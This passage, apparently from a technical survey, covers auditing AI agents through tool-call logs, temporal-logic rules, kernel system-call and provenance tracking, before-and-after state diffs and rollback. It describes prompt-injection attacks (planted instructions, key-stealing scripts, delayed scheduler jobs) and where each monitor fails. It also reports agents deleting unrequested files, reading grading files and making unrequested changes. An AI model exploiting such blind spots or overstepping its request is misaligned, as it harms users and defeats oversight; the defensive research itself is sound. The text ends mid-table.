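Alex's server provides such a pair. In H the script deletes 17 files, and in H′ it deletes only his own 15. If the script prints nothing, the log of tool calls is the same in both cases. Even a better formula, a more capable language model or a more careful auditor couldn't tell H from H′ using that log. A guess might usually be right if one kind of history is much more common, but the log would contain no evidence for one verdict over the other in this case.

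Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that a monitor can in principle give the right verdict on every history if and only if histories it cannot distinguish always deserve the same verdict. An auditor can test a log before relying on it by trying to describe a permitted history and a forbidden one that would leave identical entries. For example, if the entries omit which task an approval was for, an approval for one task looks the same as an approval for another.

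Filtering a log can also change what a rule means. Suppose a rule requires approval within the last six events, and someone removes routine diagnostic entries to save space. An approval that was ten events old may now be four events old, so the monitor accepts an action it would have flagged on the full log. Ferrando also separates attempts from completed effects. If the harness blocks an unapproved deletion, the agent has broken a rule against requesting one but not a rule against carrying one out. If the log used the same entry for attempted and completed deletions, a monitor would report deletions that never happened.

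### A test on recorded attacks

The formal study by Kekatos and colleagues shows how much the contents of a trace matter. They applied their rules to traces published with existing benchmarks, mainly AgentDojo and STAC, and ran no agents themselves. In AgentDojo, an outsider plants instructions in an email or other text that the agent reads, and each recorded run is labeled by whether the attack succeeded. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a sequence of calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step.

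Five general rules each required earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying or cancelling something, removing a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. Software assigned tools to these groups by searching their names for words such as "delete" or "transfer". Two narrower rules used data from the trace. One flagged payments to anyone who had not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data, and the other flagged emails to anyone who had not appeared in a directory entry or similar field.

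| Rule | Traces | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five general rules | STAC | 71.8% of 483 | none in the benchmark |
| Five general rules | AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 |
| Payment needs approval | AgentDojo, banking | 79.2% of 576 | 44.0% of 25 |
| Payee must be known | AgentDojo, banking | 70.0% of 576 | 24.0% of 25 |
| Sending data out needs approval | AgentDojo, office work | 42.5% of 518 | 15.2% of 46 |
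| Email recipient must be known | AgentDojo, office work | 39.2% of 518 | 10.9% of 46 |

The AgentDojo figures come from runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Across 22 sets of AgentDojo runs with different models, the general rules flagged between 48% and 92% of successful attacks and between 17% and 35% of benign runs. The monitoring software is unlikely to have caused errors, because three other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks as MonPoly.

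The general rules refer to a run's history, but that history did not affect their verdicts on AgentDojo. None of its 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval, so the condition "no earlier approval" was always true and each rule checked only whether the agent took a risky kind of action. A keyword search would have produced the same verdicts. In banking, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because making payments is a banking agent's normal work.

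The approvals are missing from AgentDojo because the user sends only one message, at the start, and has no later chance to approve anything. In STAC the user can reply, but only 3 of the 483 attacks contain an approval before the harmful step. Kekatos and colleagues also searched 1,980 runs of τ-bench, where the agent's instructions require it to get the user's confirmation before making changes. In 52.5% of those runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. The scarcity of approvals is therefore a feature of these attack benchmarks, and traces of real work may contain many more.

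Errors also arose in recognising approvals. In one STAC attack, the agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deleted something. The deletion passed the rule because the tool's name contains "confirm", although the agent made that call itself. Most of the other misses in STAC were actions that none of the five rules covered, such as editing a spam filter.

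The narrower rules do depend on history. In a banking example that Kekatos and colleagues describe, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money in both a legitimate run and an attack. The legitimate payment goes to an account in the transaction history, while the attacker's account number appears only in an email. Requiring a known payee reduced the share of benign runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but also reduced the share of attacks flagged from 79% to 70%.

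With only 25 benign banking runs, that improvement amounts to five runs. Pooling the benign runs of all the models gives better evidence. Among 700 banking runs, the narrower rule dropped 75 flags and added none. This result is highly significant, but the narrower rule could only remove flags, so it matters more that it let few attacks through in exchange. The known-payee rule is also the simple origin check mentioned earlier, which one planted line of text defeated in 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged. Without a planted line, it gives the same results as the repaired version, which links each payee to a lookup that the agent really made, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the weakness.

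Both benchmarks record the order of calls but not their times, so Kekatos and colleagues couldn't test any rule with a time limit on real traces. They ran the 24-hour consent rule on a made-up log instead, which shows that MFOTL can express such rules but not how well they work in practice. Kekatos and colleagues recommend that harnesses record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the object, the recipient, an approval identifier and the state before and after. They say the harness has all of this information when it calls a tool.

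Adding more fields to the record wouldn't help detect violations that depend on what a text means. On R-Judge, a third collection with 571 labelled records, the general rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved things like bad advice or leaked private information, which leave no distinctive sequence of actions.

### Who writes the rules?

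A monitor checks the record against the formula it is given, so someone has to translate the principal's wishes into a formula. Even specialists can lose part of the meaning. A τ-bench policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity "by email or name+zip" before doing anything else. The formula that Kamath and colleagues print for this policy accepts only a lookup by email. Applied on its own, it would flag an agent that had correctly identified the customer by name and zip code. Another policy allows refunds to the original payment method or "an existing gift card". The corresponding formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", whether or not the customer has such a card, though another rule or the refund tool itself may catch the error.

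Ordinary language is also loose about order. "Get approval and post the message" could become any of three rules in Agent-C's language. Before requires every message to have an earlier approval. After requires every approval to have a later message. Sequence requires an approval followed by a message to occur at least once. They agree when the agent gets approval and then posts, and disagree on other runs:

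| Run | Before | After | Sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval, then message | met | met | met |
| Approval, no message | met | broken | broken |
| Message, no approval | broken | met | broken |
| Neither | met | met | broken |

If Alex wants to limit what the agent may post, he needs Before. If a translator chose After instead, the rule would pass the unapproved message and flag an agent for deciding not to post. The formula would still look reasonable because it lists both events in the expected order.

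Language models can write such formulas from prose. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policies, then used the formulas to control a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the ordinary retail tasks. The agent followed the rules in every task and completed 42.11% of the tasks, the same results as with the handwritten rules. The generated rules differed from the handwritten ones and tended to include redundant checks.

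This is encouraging but doesn't show that the translation was correct. Two rules can give the same results on every task in a benchmark but differ on a case outside it. The comparison also left out the adversarial tasks, in which a user looks for something the rules should forbid but don't. And if the prose policy omits a limit, as Alex's request omits the team channel, a faithful translation will omit it too. If the model instead fills the gap with a plausible limit of its own, the monitor will enforce a rule that the principal never made.

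The link between a formula and the names in the log must be checked separately. In an early version of their study, Kekatos and colleagues included "ack" among the keywords for approvals, and it matched unrelated Slack tools. The software also mistook some read-only tools for approvals or payments. Correcting both errors, without changing the formulas, raised the share of AgentDojo attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of benign runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. The corrected keywords produced labels that exactly matched the hand-assigned ones for 47 of 54 tools.

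Elkoussy and Perez generate rules from a reference solution to each task instead of translating them from prose. The rules cover which tools the agent calls, in what order, how often and with what arguments. Blocking calls that broke a rule and warning the model improved compliance for five of the seven models tested. Such rules suit a fixed procedure, such as a medical check that must precede a recommendation. But they define authorization poorly, because an agent may depart from the reference solution and still do only what the principal permitted.

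Their compliance score needs similar care. It is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied:

score = 1 − (weight of broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)

If Alex had 50 rules of equal weight and the agent broke only the one about ownership, it would score 0.98 despite deleting Sam's files. The list of broken rules, which AgentLTL also reports, is more useful for an audit than the score.

An easy way to find mistakes in a rule is to try it on a few short invented traces before applying it to a real one. Alex can do this without reading temporal logic. He decides which of the four runs in the table above he would accept, and whoever wrote the formula compares his answers with the monitor's.

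## What do system call logs add?

No rule can find Sam's two deleted files in a log of tool calls, because the log contains only the call that started the script. But a program can delete a file only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs also need system calls to open files, start other programs or connect to other computers. The kernel can log these calls whether they come from the agent, its script or a program that the script started.

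CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) presents a tool-call monitor for coding agents that records the command to run a program, but nothing the program then does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a record can miss. An attacker adds a line to an agent's instructions telling the agent to run a script, `sync_cache.sh`, before it reports. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then performs the check the user expects. The agent's own record shows one successful tool call, while the system calls show a program opening a key file and connecting to `drop.example.net`.

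### Seventeen deletions behind one tool call

Linux has a built-in logging system called Audit. An administrator writes rules about which system calls to log, and the kernel sends the matching ones to a background program that writes them to a file. Red Hat's *Auditing the system* includes sample rules for logging deletions, access to a particular file and the start of a particular program. With rules of these kinds in place, Alex's script would leave roughly the following entries:

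| Logged event | Count | Allowed by Alex's request? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Script started by the agent's process | 1 | yes |
| File deleted, owner Alex | 15 | yes |
| File deleted, owner Sam | 2 | no |
| Credentials file opened for reading | 1 | no |
| Nightly job's settings opened for writing | 1 | no |

The last column is Alex's judgement, but everything else comes from the log. Each event consists of several records with the same time and serial number. One record lists the system call, the program, its process, the parent process and whether the call succeeded. Another lists the file's path and the user who owned it. An auditor can therefore check the ownership rule even if the file no longer exists, as long as Alex and Sam have separate accounts. If their team shares one account, all 17 files have the same owner.

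The log shows that the script opened the settings file for writing, but not which setting changed, so the auditor also needs a copy of the file from before the run. Audit records a login ID that stays the same even when a process switches to another account, but an agent running under Alex's account has the same login ID as Alex. The auditor has to trace the chain of parent processes to tell the agent's deletions from those Alex made by hand, so it would be simpler to give the agent its own account.

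Audit also misses any event that its rules don't cover. Red Hat's sample rule for logging deletions skips processes without a login ID, and background services normally don't have one. An agent running as a service could therefore delete files without that rule logging it.

Most of the newer tools for monitoring agents use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel. According to the *eBPF Documentation*, such a program runs whenever execution reaches a chosen point, such as the start of a system call. Before loading the program, the kernel verifies that it will finish and won't crash the system. By default, only privileged processes can load one. An eBPF program can discard irrelevant events before they leave the kernel, which keeps the log manageable. It can also attach to functions in ordinary programs, including the functions that encrypt an agent's traffic with its language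 model.

### From a list of calls to a graph

Security researchers were using system calls to detect intruders by the 1990s. Early detectors learned the short sequences of calls that a program made in normal use and flagged unfamiliar ones. Such a detector would not help Alex much, because his agent deleted Sam's files with the same call it used to delete Alex's, and only the path and owner differed.

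Later work examined how events depend on one another. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Inam, Chen and colleagues, describes parsing log entries one by one into a dependency graph that shows how the system reached its current state. *PIDSMaker* (2026) defines a provenance graph as one whose nodes are processes, files and network connections, and whose edges are interactions between them, usually labelled with the type of system call and the time. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) argues that such a graph preserves the historical context that a flat log lacks.

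Alex's run would produce these paths, among others:

- agent → shell → script → Sam's file
- credentials file → script → agent → team channel
- script → nightly job's settings → nightly job

Sam can use the first path without knowing that an agent was involved. He finds the deletion of his file in the log, then the process that deleted it, then that process's parent, and so on until he reaches the agent. In *Backtracking Intrusions*, King and Chen introduced a tool that works backwards in this way from a suspicious file, and used it to find how attackers had broken into computers set up as bait.

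The second path, from the credentials to the team channel, gives Alex a reason to read the message, but it doesn't prove that the message disclosed the credentials. The message may have said only that the clean-up was finished. *ProGQL* (2025) explains that existing methods infer dependencies mainly from the order of events, which leads to "dependency explosion". If an agent reads 200 files and then sends one message, the graph links the message to all 200. A busy system has many such paths to follow, since these graphs can grow to millions of nodes and edges.

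### The semantic gap

Alex's request was about old build files, while the kernel's log records paths, processes and network addresses. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the distance between an agent's intent and its low-level actions the semantic gap. For example, the message to the team channel appears in the log as a connection to the chat service, and fetching old messages from the same service would leave much the same entry.

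For example, an agent that is supposed to tidy up some code might read a web page with hidden instructions and insert a backdoor instead. The tool-call log would show that a script ran successfully, and the system log would show a shell process writing to a file. Neither log would show that the user didn't want that edit.

Bühler and colleagues tested how well an auditor can detect attacks using fixed rules, without knowing the request. Their rules flag four kinds of event: reading secrets, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting unlisted hosts. The researchers hid each of five attacks in a script that came with the agent's instructions, and ran every task five times with the attack and five times without. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that included one. The rules caught 14 of those 18, and raised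 no alarm in the 32 runs where the agent didn't carry out an attack.

All four misses came from the same attack, which added an outside address to a project's version-control settings so that someone could later send the code there. The rules missed it because they allow any change inside the workspace. The rules would also miss the deletion of Sam's two files if the shared build folder counted as the workspace. A rule about file owners would catch that deletion, but someone has to derive the rule from what Alex asked for.

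In a second test, Bühler and colleagues ran three models on 77 tasks, three times each, and kept the 88 model-task pairs that passed the task's tests in all three runs. Two of the researchers then read summaries of the programs, files and hosts each run had used. They flagged 16 of the 88 pairs for activity unrelated to the task. In 6 of these, the agent had read the files used to grade it, and in 8 it had contacted a service that they considered irrelevant. One of the 8 involved a web search during a task to find fabricated citations. Many users would consider such a search part of the job. The system log made the search easy to find, but whether it was out of scope depends on how one reads the request.

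### Linking the model's messages to kernel events

AgentSight, the tool that Zheng and colleagues built, tries to close the gap by recording both sides. It attaches eBPF programs to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's traffic, so it can copy the prompts and the model's replies as plain text. Other eBPF programs record the processes that the agent and its descendants start, the files they open and the connections they make. AgentSight then uses three signals to match a reply with the events that followed:

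- Process lineage: the event came from the agent or one of its descendants.
- Time: the event happened shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Arguments: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether anything looks suspicious.

On Alex's server, AgentSight would rely mostly on lineage. A reply containing only "run the clean-up script" doesn't include the names of Sam's files, and a slow script may still be deleting files after the time window has closed. But the script is a child process of the agent, so AgentSight can still attribute its deletions to the agent. If the agent has several scripts running, it may be less clear which reply led to the deletions.

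Zheng and colleagues tested detection on a single attack. An agent building a program followed the program's instructions to a web page with a hidden prompt, then sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. This shows the method can work, but one attack isn't enough to estimate how often it misses attacks, and the researchers don't report how often it flags harmless runs.

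Tracking by process lineage misses actions that another program carries out later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds an hourly job to the system's scheduler and then exits. An hour later the scheduler, which isn't a descendant of the agent, runs the job and opens a connection that gives an attacker control of the machine. The paper infers from AgentSight's design that it wouldn't record the scheduler's actions and that the delay is far longer than its time window, but leaves a side-by-side test to future work.

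Their own tool, AgentLoupe, attaches a label to whatever the agent touches. When the agent sends a new prompt to the model, an eBPF program assigns the prompt a number. The label with that number then spreads by fixed steps:

1. A process passes its label to any process it starts.
2. A labelled process that writes to a file labels the file.
3. A process that later opens or executes the file takes on the label.
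4. Network connections between processes carry the label in a similar way.

In the scheduler attack, the job's script kept its label until the scheduler ran it, so AgentLoupe traced the attacker's connection back to the exchange with the model that had produced the script. In a second test, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a file that agents read at startup. In a later session, an agent read the file and followed the instruction, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

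Alex's nightly job has the same structure. The agent's script labels the settings file, and the job takes on the label when it opens the file that night. The label then covers everything the job does, including its usual nightly work. To limit this, AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new label and records only a pointer to the old one. Bao and colleagues say that dependency explosion is still a risk and that they haven't measured how often labels are wrong or missing.

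Agent-Warden, from Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, also follows influence through files but doesn't read the model's traffic. It marks the agent's process at the start and updates the marks after every event:

τ′ = τ ∨ (τ ⊗ C)

Here τ is a row of zeros and ones with one place for every process and file, and a 1 means "marked". C describes the event, with a 1 in row i and column j if the event passes influence from i to j. The product τ ⊗ C marks j if i already had a mark, and the "or" (∨) keeps the earlier marks. When Alex's script writes to the settings file, C links the script to the file, and the file gains a mark. When the nightly job reads the file, C links the file to the job, and the job gains a mark too.

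Four kinds of event pass marks on: a process starting another, a process writing to a file, a process reading a file, and a child process ending, which marks its parent. The fourth rule keeps track of short-lived helper processes, but it marks the parent even if the parent never used the child's results. Cui and colleagues note that if the original parent has already ended, the mark may go to a system process such as systemd, which starts most services on a Linux machine. Every service that systemd started afterwards would then be marked under the first rule.

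Cui and colleagues ran one scripted scenario 30 times with each of two versions of Agent-Warden on each of two machines. The agent's script wrote a file, another process renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, while Langfuse, which records the agent's activity at the application level, could not trace it past the file. The result shows that Agent-Warden is consistent, but it provides little evidence about whether the tool reports false links, because the researchers designed the scenario to produce the chain they were checking for.

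Agent-Warden also doesn't track network connections or files that a program accesses through memory instead of by ordinary reads and writes, and it can lose its marks when the machine restarts or runs short of memory. Deletion isn't one of the six operations it tracks, so it would record the change to the nightly job but not the 17 deletions. The current release of AgentSight does record deleted files.

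The cost of these tools in running time is small:

| Tool | Workload | Added running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSight | Three coding tasks, 3 runs each | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | Three coding tasks, 5 runs each | 1.7–4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | The same three tasks, 5 runs each | 4.5–8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Bursts of process and file operations, 90 rounds | 0.2–3.5% |

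Agents vary so much from run to run that three or five runs can't measure differences this small precisely. Bühler and colleagues compared ten runs with monitoring and ten without on each of 12 tasks. They found no significant slowdown, but calculated that confirming the differences they saw would take 30 to 18,200 runs per condition.

### Can the kernel's log decide the case?

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for systems that control agents' actions, argues that kernel monitoring is not enough on its own. It separates actions that are always forbidden from actions that depend on context. A kernel monitor can enforce a ban on a file path or a network address. But if an agent reads customer records and then emails a business partner, it may be doing what the user asked or leaking the data. Deleting database records also looks dangerous,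 unless the user said "clean up my test data". The system calls may be the same whether or not the user asked for the action, and the kernel has no access to the conversation.

A system that relies only on kernel monitoring therefore can't comply with AARM. Errico recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop, because it is very hard to bypass from outside the kernel, and would leave decisions that depend on context to a monitor with access to the session.

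Errico's argument is about monitors that must decide before an action takes effect. An auditor who works afterwards has more information. Alex can apply his ownership rule to the 17 deletions in the log, supplying the context that the log lacks. To check the message to the team channel, he also needs the harness's record of what the agent posted.

### Actions that leave no local trace

Suppose Alex's team kept its build files with a cloud storage provider. The agent would delete them by sending requests over the network, and a single connection could carry all 17. The kernel on Alex's server would log that connection but no deletions. Only the provider's records would list the deleted files, unless someone had captured the agent's traffic before it was encrypted. The same applies to email, calendars, payments and most other office work. Errico points out that the customer can't install a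 kernel monitor at all if the agent itself runs on a vendor's computers, as many commercial assistants do.

A monitor can capture traffic before encryption only if it watches the function that encrypts it. AgentLoupe covers two widely used encryption libraries, OpenSSL and BoringSSL. If the agent's script uses another library, AgentLoupe can record the connection but not what the script sent. It also copies at most about 128 kilobytes of each encrypted record and flags the rest as missing.

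The credentials are the hardest part of Alex's case to follow up. The log shows that the script opened the file. If the script sent the contents to another computer, which then used them to log in to the team's database, Alex's kernel would not record the login. The database would record it, but under the name of the credentials' owner. To tell such a login from a legitimate one, Alex needs the database's log, with the time and network address of every login since the script ran.

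## What does comparing the environment before and after reveal?

Each kind of log discussed so far misses actions that took a route it didn't monitor. Alex can instead look at what the actions left behind by comparing the server before the run with the server afterwards. The list of differences is the run's state diff.

The idea comes from intrusion detection. In 1992 Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University wrote Tripwire, a program that stores a short code computed from the contents of each important file, along with details such as its owner and permissions. When an administrator runs it later, Tripwire recomputes the codes and lists the files that have appeared, disappeared or changed. It can reveal an intruder's changes even if nobody noticed the break-in. The administrator also specifies which changes to expect. For instance, a log file may grow, but a system program should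 stay the same.

The procedure for an agent is similar:

1. Take a snapshot of everything the agent could change.
2. Run the agent until it and any sub-agents have finished.
3. Take a second snapshot and list the differences.
4. Remove the differences that would have arisen without the agent.
5. Test each remaining difference against the changes the principal allowed.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, define three kinds of difference between two snapshots of a database:

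added = After \ Before

deleted = Before \ After

modified = {(x, x′) : x and x′ have the same key, and x ≠ x′}

A key is an identifier that stays the same when someone edits the record. The first two formulas must compare only the keys. Otherwise, an edited record would also show up as a deletion and an addition. In a file system, if the path is the key, a renamed file looks like a deletion and an addition.

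Let Δ contain all the differences, N the expected noise and A the authorized changes. The unexplained changes are then

U = Δ \ (N ∪ A)

On Alex's server, Δ might look like this:

| Difference | Count | Belongs to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alex's build files deleted | 15 | A |
| Server's activity log grew | 1 | N |
| Sam's build files deleted | 2 | U |
| Nightly job's settings modified | 1 | U |

Three of the 19 differences remain unexplained, and all three are violations. Alex also has both versions of the settings file, so he can see which setting changed.

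The diff doesn't show that the agent read the credentials, because reading them changes nothing. Alex needs the kernel's log for that. The message to the team channel isn't in the diff either, because the chat service stores it, but a snapshot of the channel would include it.

A file that the agent deleted and later put back doesn't appear either, unless Alex takes a snapshot between the two steps.

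The final state can show whether a requested change happened even when a log of tool calls doesn't. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models tasks in which the first attempt to change something returned an ambiguous status. The change had taken effect in half of the runs. Of the 310 runs that reached such a reply, 235 contained neither a successful check of the state nor a successful retry. An auditor reading one of those transcripts would see the same ambiguous reply whether or not the change had happened, and would have to check the system itself.

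### Choosing what to ignore

A working server changes all the time, and a diff full of timestamps and cache files is of little use. Agent-Diff, a benchmark by Pysklo and colleagues, ignores particular fields, such as a record's last-updated time. Every other difference must match an expected change, or the run fails.

Ignoring whole directories is riskier. Chen and colleagues leave several fast-changing directories out of Cordon's snapshots to reduce overhead. One of these is `.git`, where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history and settings. An auditor who left out the same directory could miss the attack that added an outside address to those settings and got past Bühler and colleagues' rules.

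Alex can identify the noise by comparing two snapshots taken while no agent is running. He should then describe it as narrowly as he can, for example by counting new lines at the end of a log as noise but not changes to its old lines.

### Whose change was it?

The formula for U assumes that every difference outside N comes from the agent. Benchmarks can guarantee this. Agent-Diff gives each run its own imitation of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services, with a separate database, so nobody else can change anything.

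Alex's server is shared. If Sam deletes one of his own files during the run, the diff shows three of Sam's files missing, but not who deleted each one. To find out, Alex has to match each difference with a log that names the process or account responsible. Using both helps because the diff includes changes that the log's rules didn't cover, while the log identifies what made the changes it did cover. A difference with no log entry deserves a closer look, because something changed the file by a route that the log didn't record.

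The alternative is to let the agent work on a private copy, as coding agents often do, and merge its changes afterwards. Any difference in the copy is then the agent's doing.

Cloud services are harder to compare. A customer normally can't take a snapshot of the provider's database, only export what the service's interface makes available. A large export takes time, and if colleagues keep working during it, the result mixes records from different moments. The export may also omit some effects, such as notifications. Pysklo and colleagues left notifications out of their imitation services because the agent can't see them and they don't affect the score, but an auditor has to include them because they are among the agent's effects.

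### Testing that nothing else changed

Suppose a test for Alex's task checks only that his 15 build files are gone. The agent would pass no matter what else it had deleted. To catch other deletions, the test must also enforce a frame condition, which is a requirement that nothing else changed.

AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, tests for both. In one of its tasks, the agent sends payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which database tables changed and whether any existing request was edited or deleted, and they compare each new request with the share its recipient owes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) found that an agent could still send one request twice and pass. The tests match requests by recipient and don't count them, so they miss the duplicate. The formula in *Task Success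 Is Not Enough* misses duplicates too.

Abrich looked for such gaps by taking the correct solutions to 48 tasks and repeating the last write in each. The tests rejected 9 of the altered runs. Another 33 passed, but in those the repeated call added no further write. The remaining 6 passed despite a real duplicate, either a second payment request or a song added twice to a queue. An extra test for each type of task, which counted the new records, rejected all 6 and still accepted the correct solutions. However, an earlier agent run that had also started playing music nobody had asked for still passed both the old and the new tests.

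Agents also make this mistake when no one introduces it deliberately. Of AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of those made the same call twice. At least 6 of the 29 left a duplicate in the database. All 29 failed the tests, so no run passed because of the gap.

WorkArena, where agents fill in forms on the business platform ServiceNow, checks for extra changes using a flag that a script in the web page sets when the agent edits a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which normally clears the flag. When Abrich ran the verifier once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which an extra field had been filled in. Running it after every field caught many such edits, but it still passed all 8 runs that filled in a text or reference field last. A version that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 altered runs in a further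 test and accepted all 12 correct ones. Abrich also suggests comparing the saved record's other fields with their default values, which wouldn't require a flag.

Both verifiers were much better at checking the requested work. Across the two benchmarks, Abrich planted 261 omissions and wrong values, and the verifiers rejected all but 9, which turned out to be harmless. Abrich chose the alterations after reading the verifiers' code, so these numbers don't measure how often ordinary errors get through. But Abrich also cites a test with a similar pattern, in which Sun altered valid final states in three benchmarks. The benchmarks' own checks rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all unrequested changes.

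*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) also grades only the final state, in simulated sales, finance and support software. It uses negative assertions, which test that a particular unwanted change is absent, so an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. According to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which reports a language model's results on the benchmark, the scoring removes any credit an agent could earn by doing nothing. Under the strict score, a run passes only if every assertion holds.

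Negative assertions, like any list of prohibitions, catch only what their writer thought to include. A test that Sam's files still exist would miss the nightly job, but Agent-Diff would catch it because it requires an explanation for every change. That rule can also fail an agent for reaching a different but equally acceptable result, such as a correct report saved under another name.

### An audit of enterprise agents

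*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, the software-development platform GitLab and the business-management system ERPNext. The validators inspect the platform before and after each run, but only to confirm that the requested result was absent at first and present at the end. An agent that creates the requested record twice therefore passes. Because the validators could not detect extra changes like this, the researchers audited the requests the agents made instead.

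The researchers examined every request in the traces that tried to change something. They covered 2,911 runs by agents that used a command line and 2,914 by agents that chose from a fixed set of tools. They left out agents that used a browser because, in those traces, a click that submits a form looks the same as a click that opens a menu.

| | Command-line agents | Fixed-tool agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
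| Runs with an attempted change | 73.0% | 47.4% |
| Attempted changes per run | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| Attempts the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
| Runs that created two records instead of one | 2 of 200 | none |
| Runs that tried to change something when asked only for information | 9 of 465 | 2 of 466 |

One of the two runs with a duplicate had counted as a success, because the validator checked only whether a matching record existed. The clearest unrequested change came from a GitLab task to read the token for a news feed. Three of the four models tried to replace the token instead.

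These rates are far below those in most of the studies described earlier. The wording of the tasks probably explains part of the gap, since Bechard and colleagues removed ambiguity from their requests, and agents overstep more when a request is vague. The counts also cover only duplicates on tasks that asked for one record and changes on tasks that asked for none. An agent that updated the right ticket and then closed the one next to it would not be counted.

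An auditor also can't always tell from an agent's requests what they changed. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the fixed-tool agents had no suitable tool and most often created a script that ran on the server with all the rights of the agent's account. The trace contains the request to create the script, but an auditor would need a diff of the platform to see what the script changed. Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that measuring unintended changes properly requires validators that check that no such changes occurred.

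### Rolling back

The first snapshot also contains Sam's two files and the old setting, which Alex needs for repairs. He should restore only those, because restoring the whole server would bring back his own 15 files and discard everything his colleagues have done since. Before restoring anything, he should save the second snapshot, because a restored settings file no longer shows what the agent did to it.

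A snapshot of Alex's server can't reverse a change in someone else's database. For that he needs a compensating action, a separate step that undoes it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, combine the two methods. Their system, Planarian, runs the agent's local tools in an isolated environment and sends its requests to outside services through a proxy. To record a point to return to, Planarian:

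1. waits for running tool calls to finish and blocks new ones
2. freezes the agent's processes and saves their memory, copying only what has changed since the last time where possible
3. takes a snapshot of the file system, which copies no files
4. notes how many outside requests the proxy has handled so far
5. unfreezes the processes.

For databases, the proxy turns each statement that changes data into three, which succeed or fail together. The first saves the rows that the original statement will affect, the second runs that statement, and the third records the keys of the rows it changed or added. To roll back, Planarian undoes the database changes in reverse order and then restores the local files and processes. The saved rows would be useful to an auditor even without a rollback, because they amount to a small diff for each of the agent's database requests, without other people's changes.

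Guo and colleagues replayed recorded tool calls, taking a snapshot after each one, to measure the slowdown. Planarian added 1% to the running time of nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% to that of 16 software-configuration tasks. Saving a full copy each time added 20% and 59%, respectively. On 50 tasks with a remote database, Planarian added 3% overall, although each database request took 1.3 times as long. The slowdown is small partly because Planarian does much of its processing while the agent is waiting for the language model.

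The prototype's compensating actions cover only database statements, and Planarian refuses any request it couldn't reverse. Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is working on. If Sam corrected a customer's address after the agent had edited it, restoring the old row would also erase Sam's correction.

### Holding effects back

Cordon avoids some of these repairs by delaying the effects. It treats a whole task as one database transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. While the agent works, its file changes go into a separate "shadow" copy. The agent can see and build on these changes, but nobody else can see them. Messages and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce each change and message.

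When the task is ready, Cordon checks everything together. It may commit a transaction T only if three conditions hold:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

C stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy, and T must be valid under all of them. E contains the outgoing effects, which must still be in the outbox. W and D are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse. If the check fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the outgoing effects.

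If Alex's agent had run under Cordon, the shadow copy would have contained all 17 deletions and the changed setting at the time of the check. A rule about ownership could have stopped the transaction while Sam's files were still intact. Cordon would need that rule because the list of staged deletions doesn't show which ones Alex wanted.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which an agent without protection always caused a forbidden effect. Cordon prevented the effect in all 45, while checks modelled on existing defences prevented it in 14. The researchers designed the tasks around risks that appear only when several steps are considered together, which is where Cordon should do best. On samples from two ordinary benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it.

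The 45 risky tasks took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 22.7% longer when someone approved every flagged effect and 21.8% longer when someone approved some and refused others. They took 7.5% less time when someone refused every flagged effect, because the agent stopped early. These figures include waits for approval, which would be less frequent in everyday work.

The researchers also compared Cordon's rollback with the Git commands that many developers would use. They ran five scripted mistakes three times each and then checked whether the task could continue:

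| Method | Median rollback time | Median differences left | Task could continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
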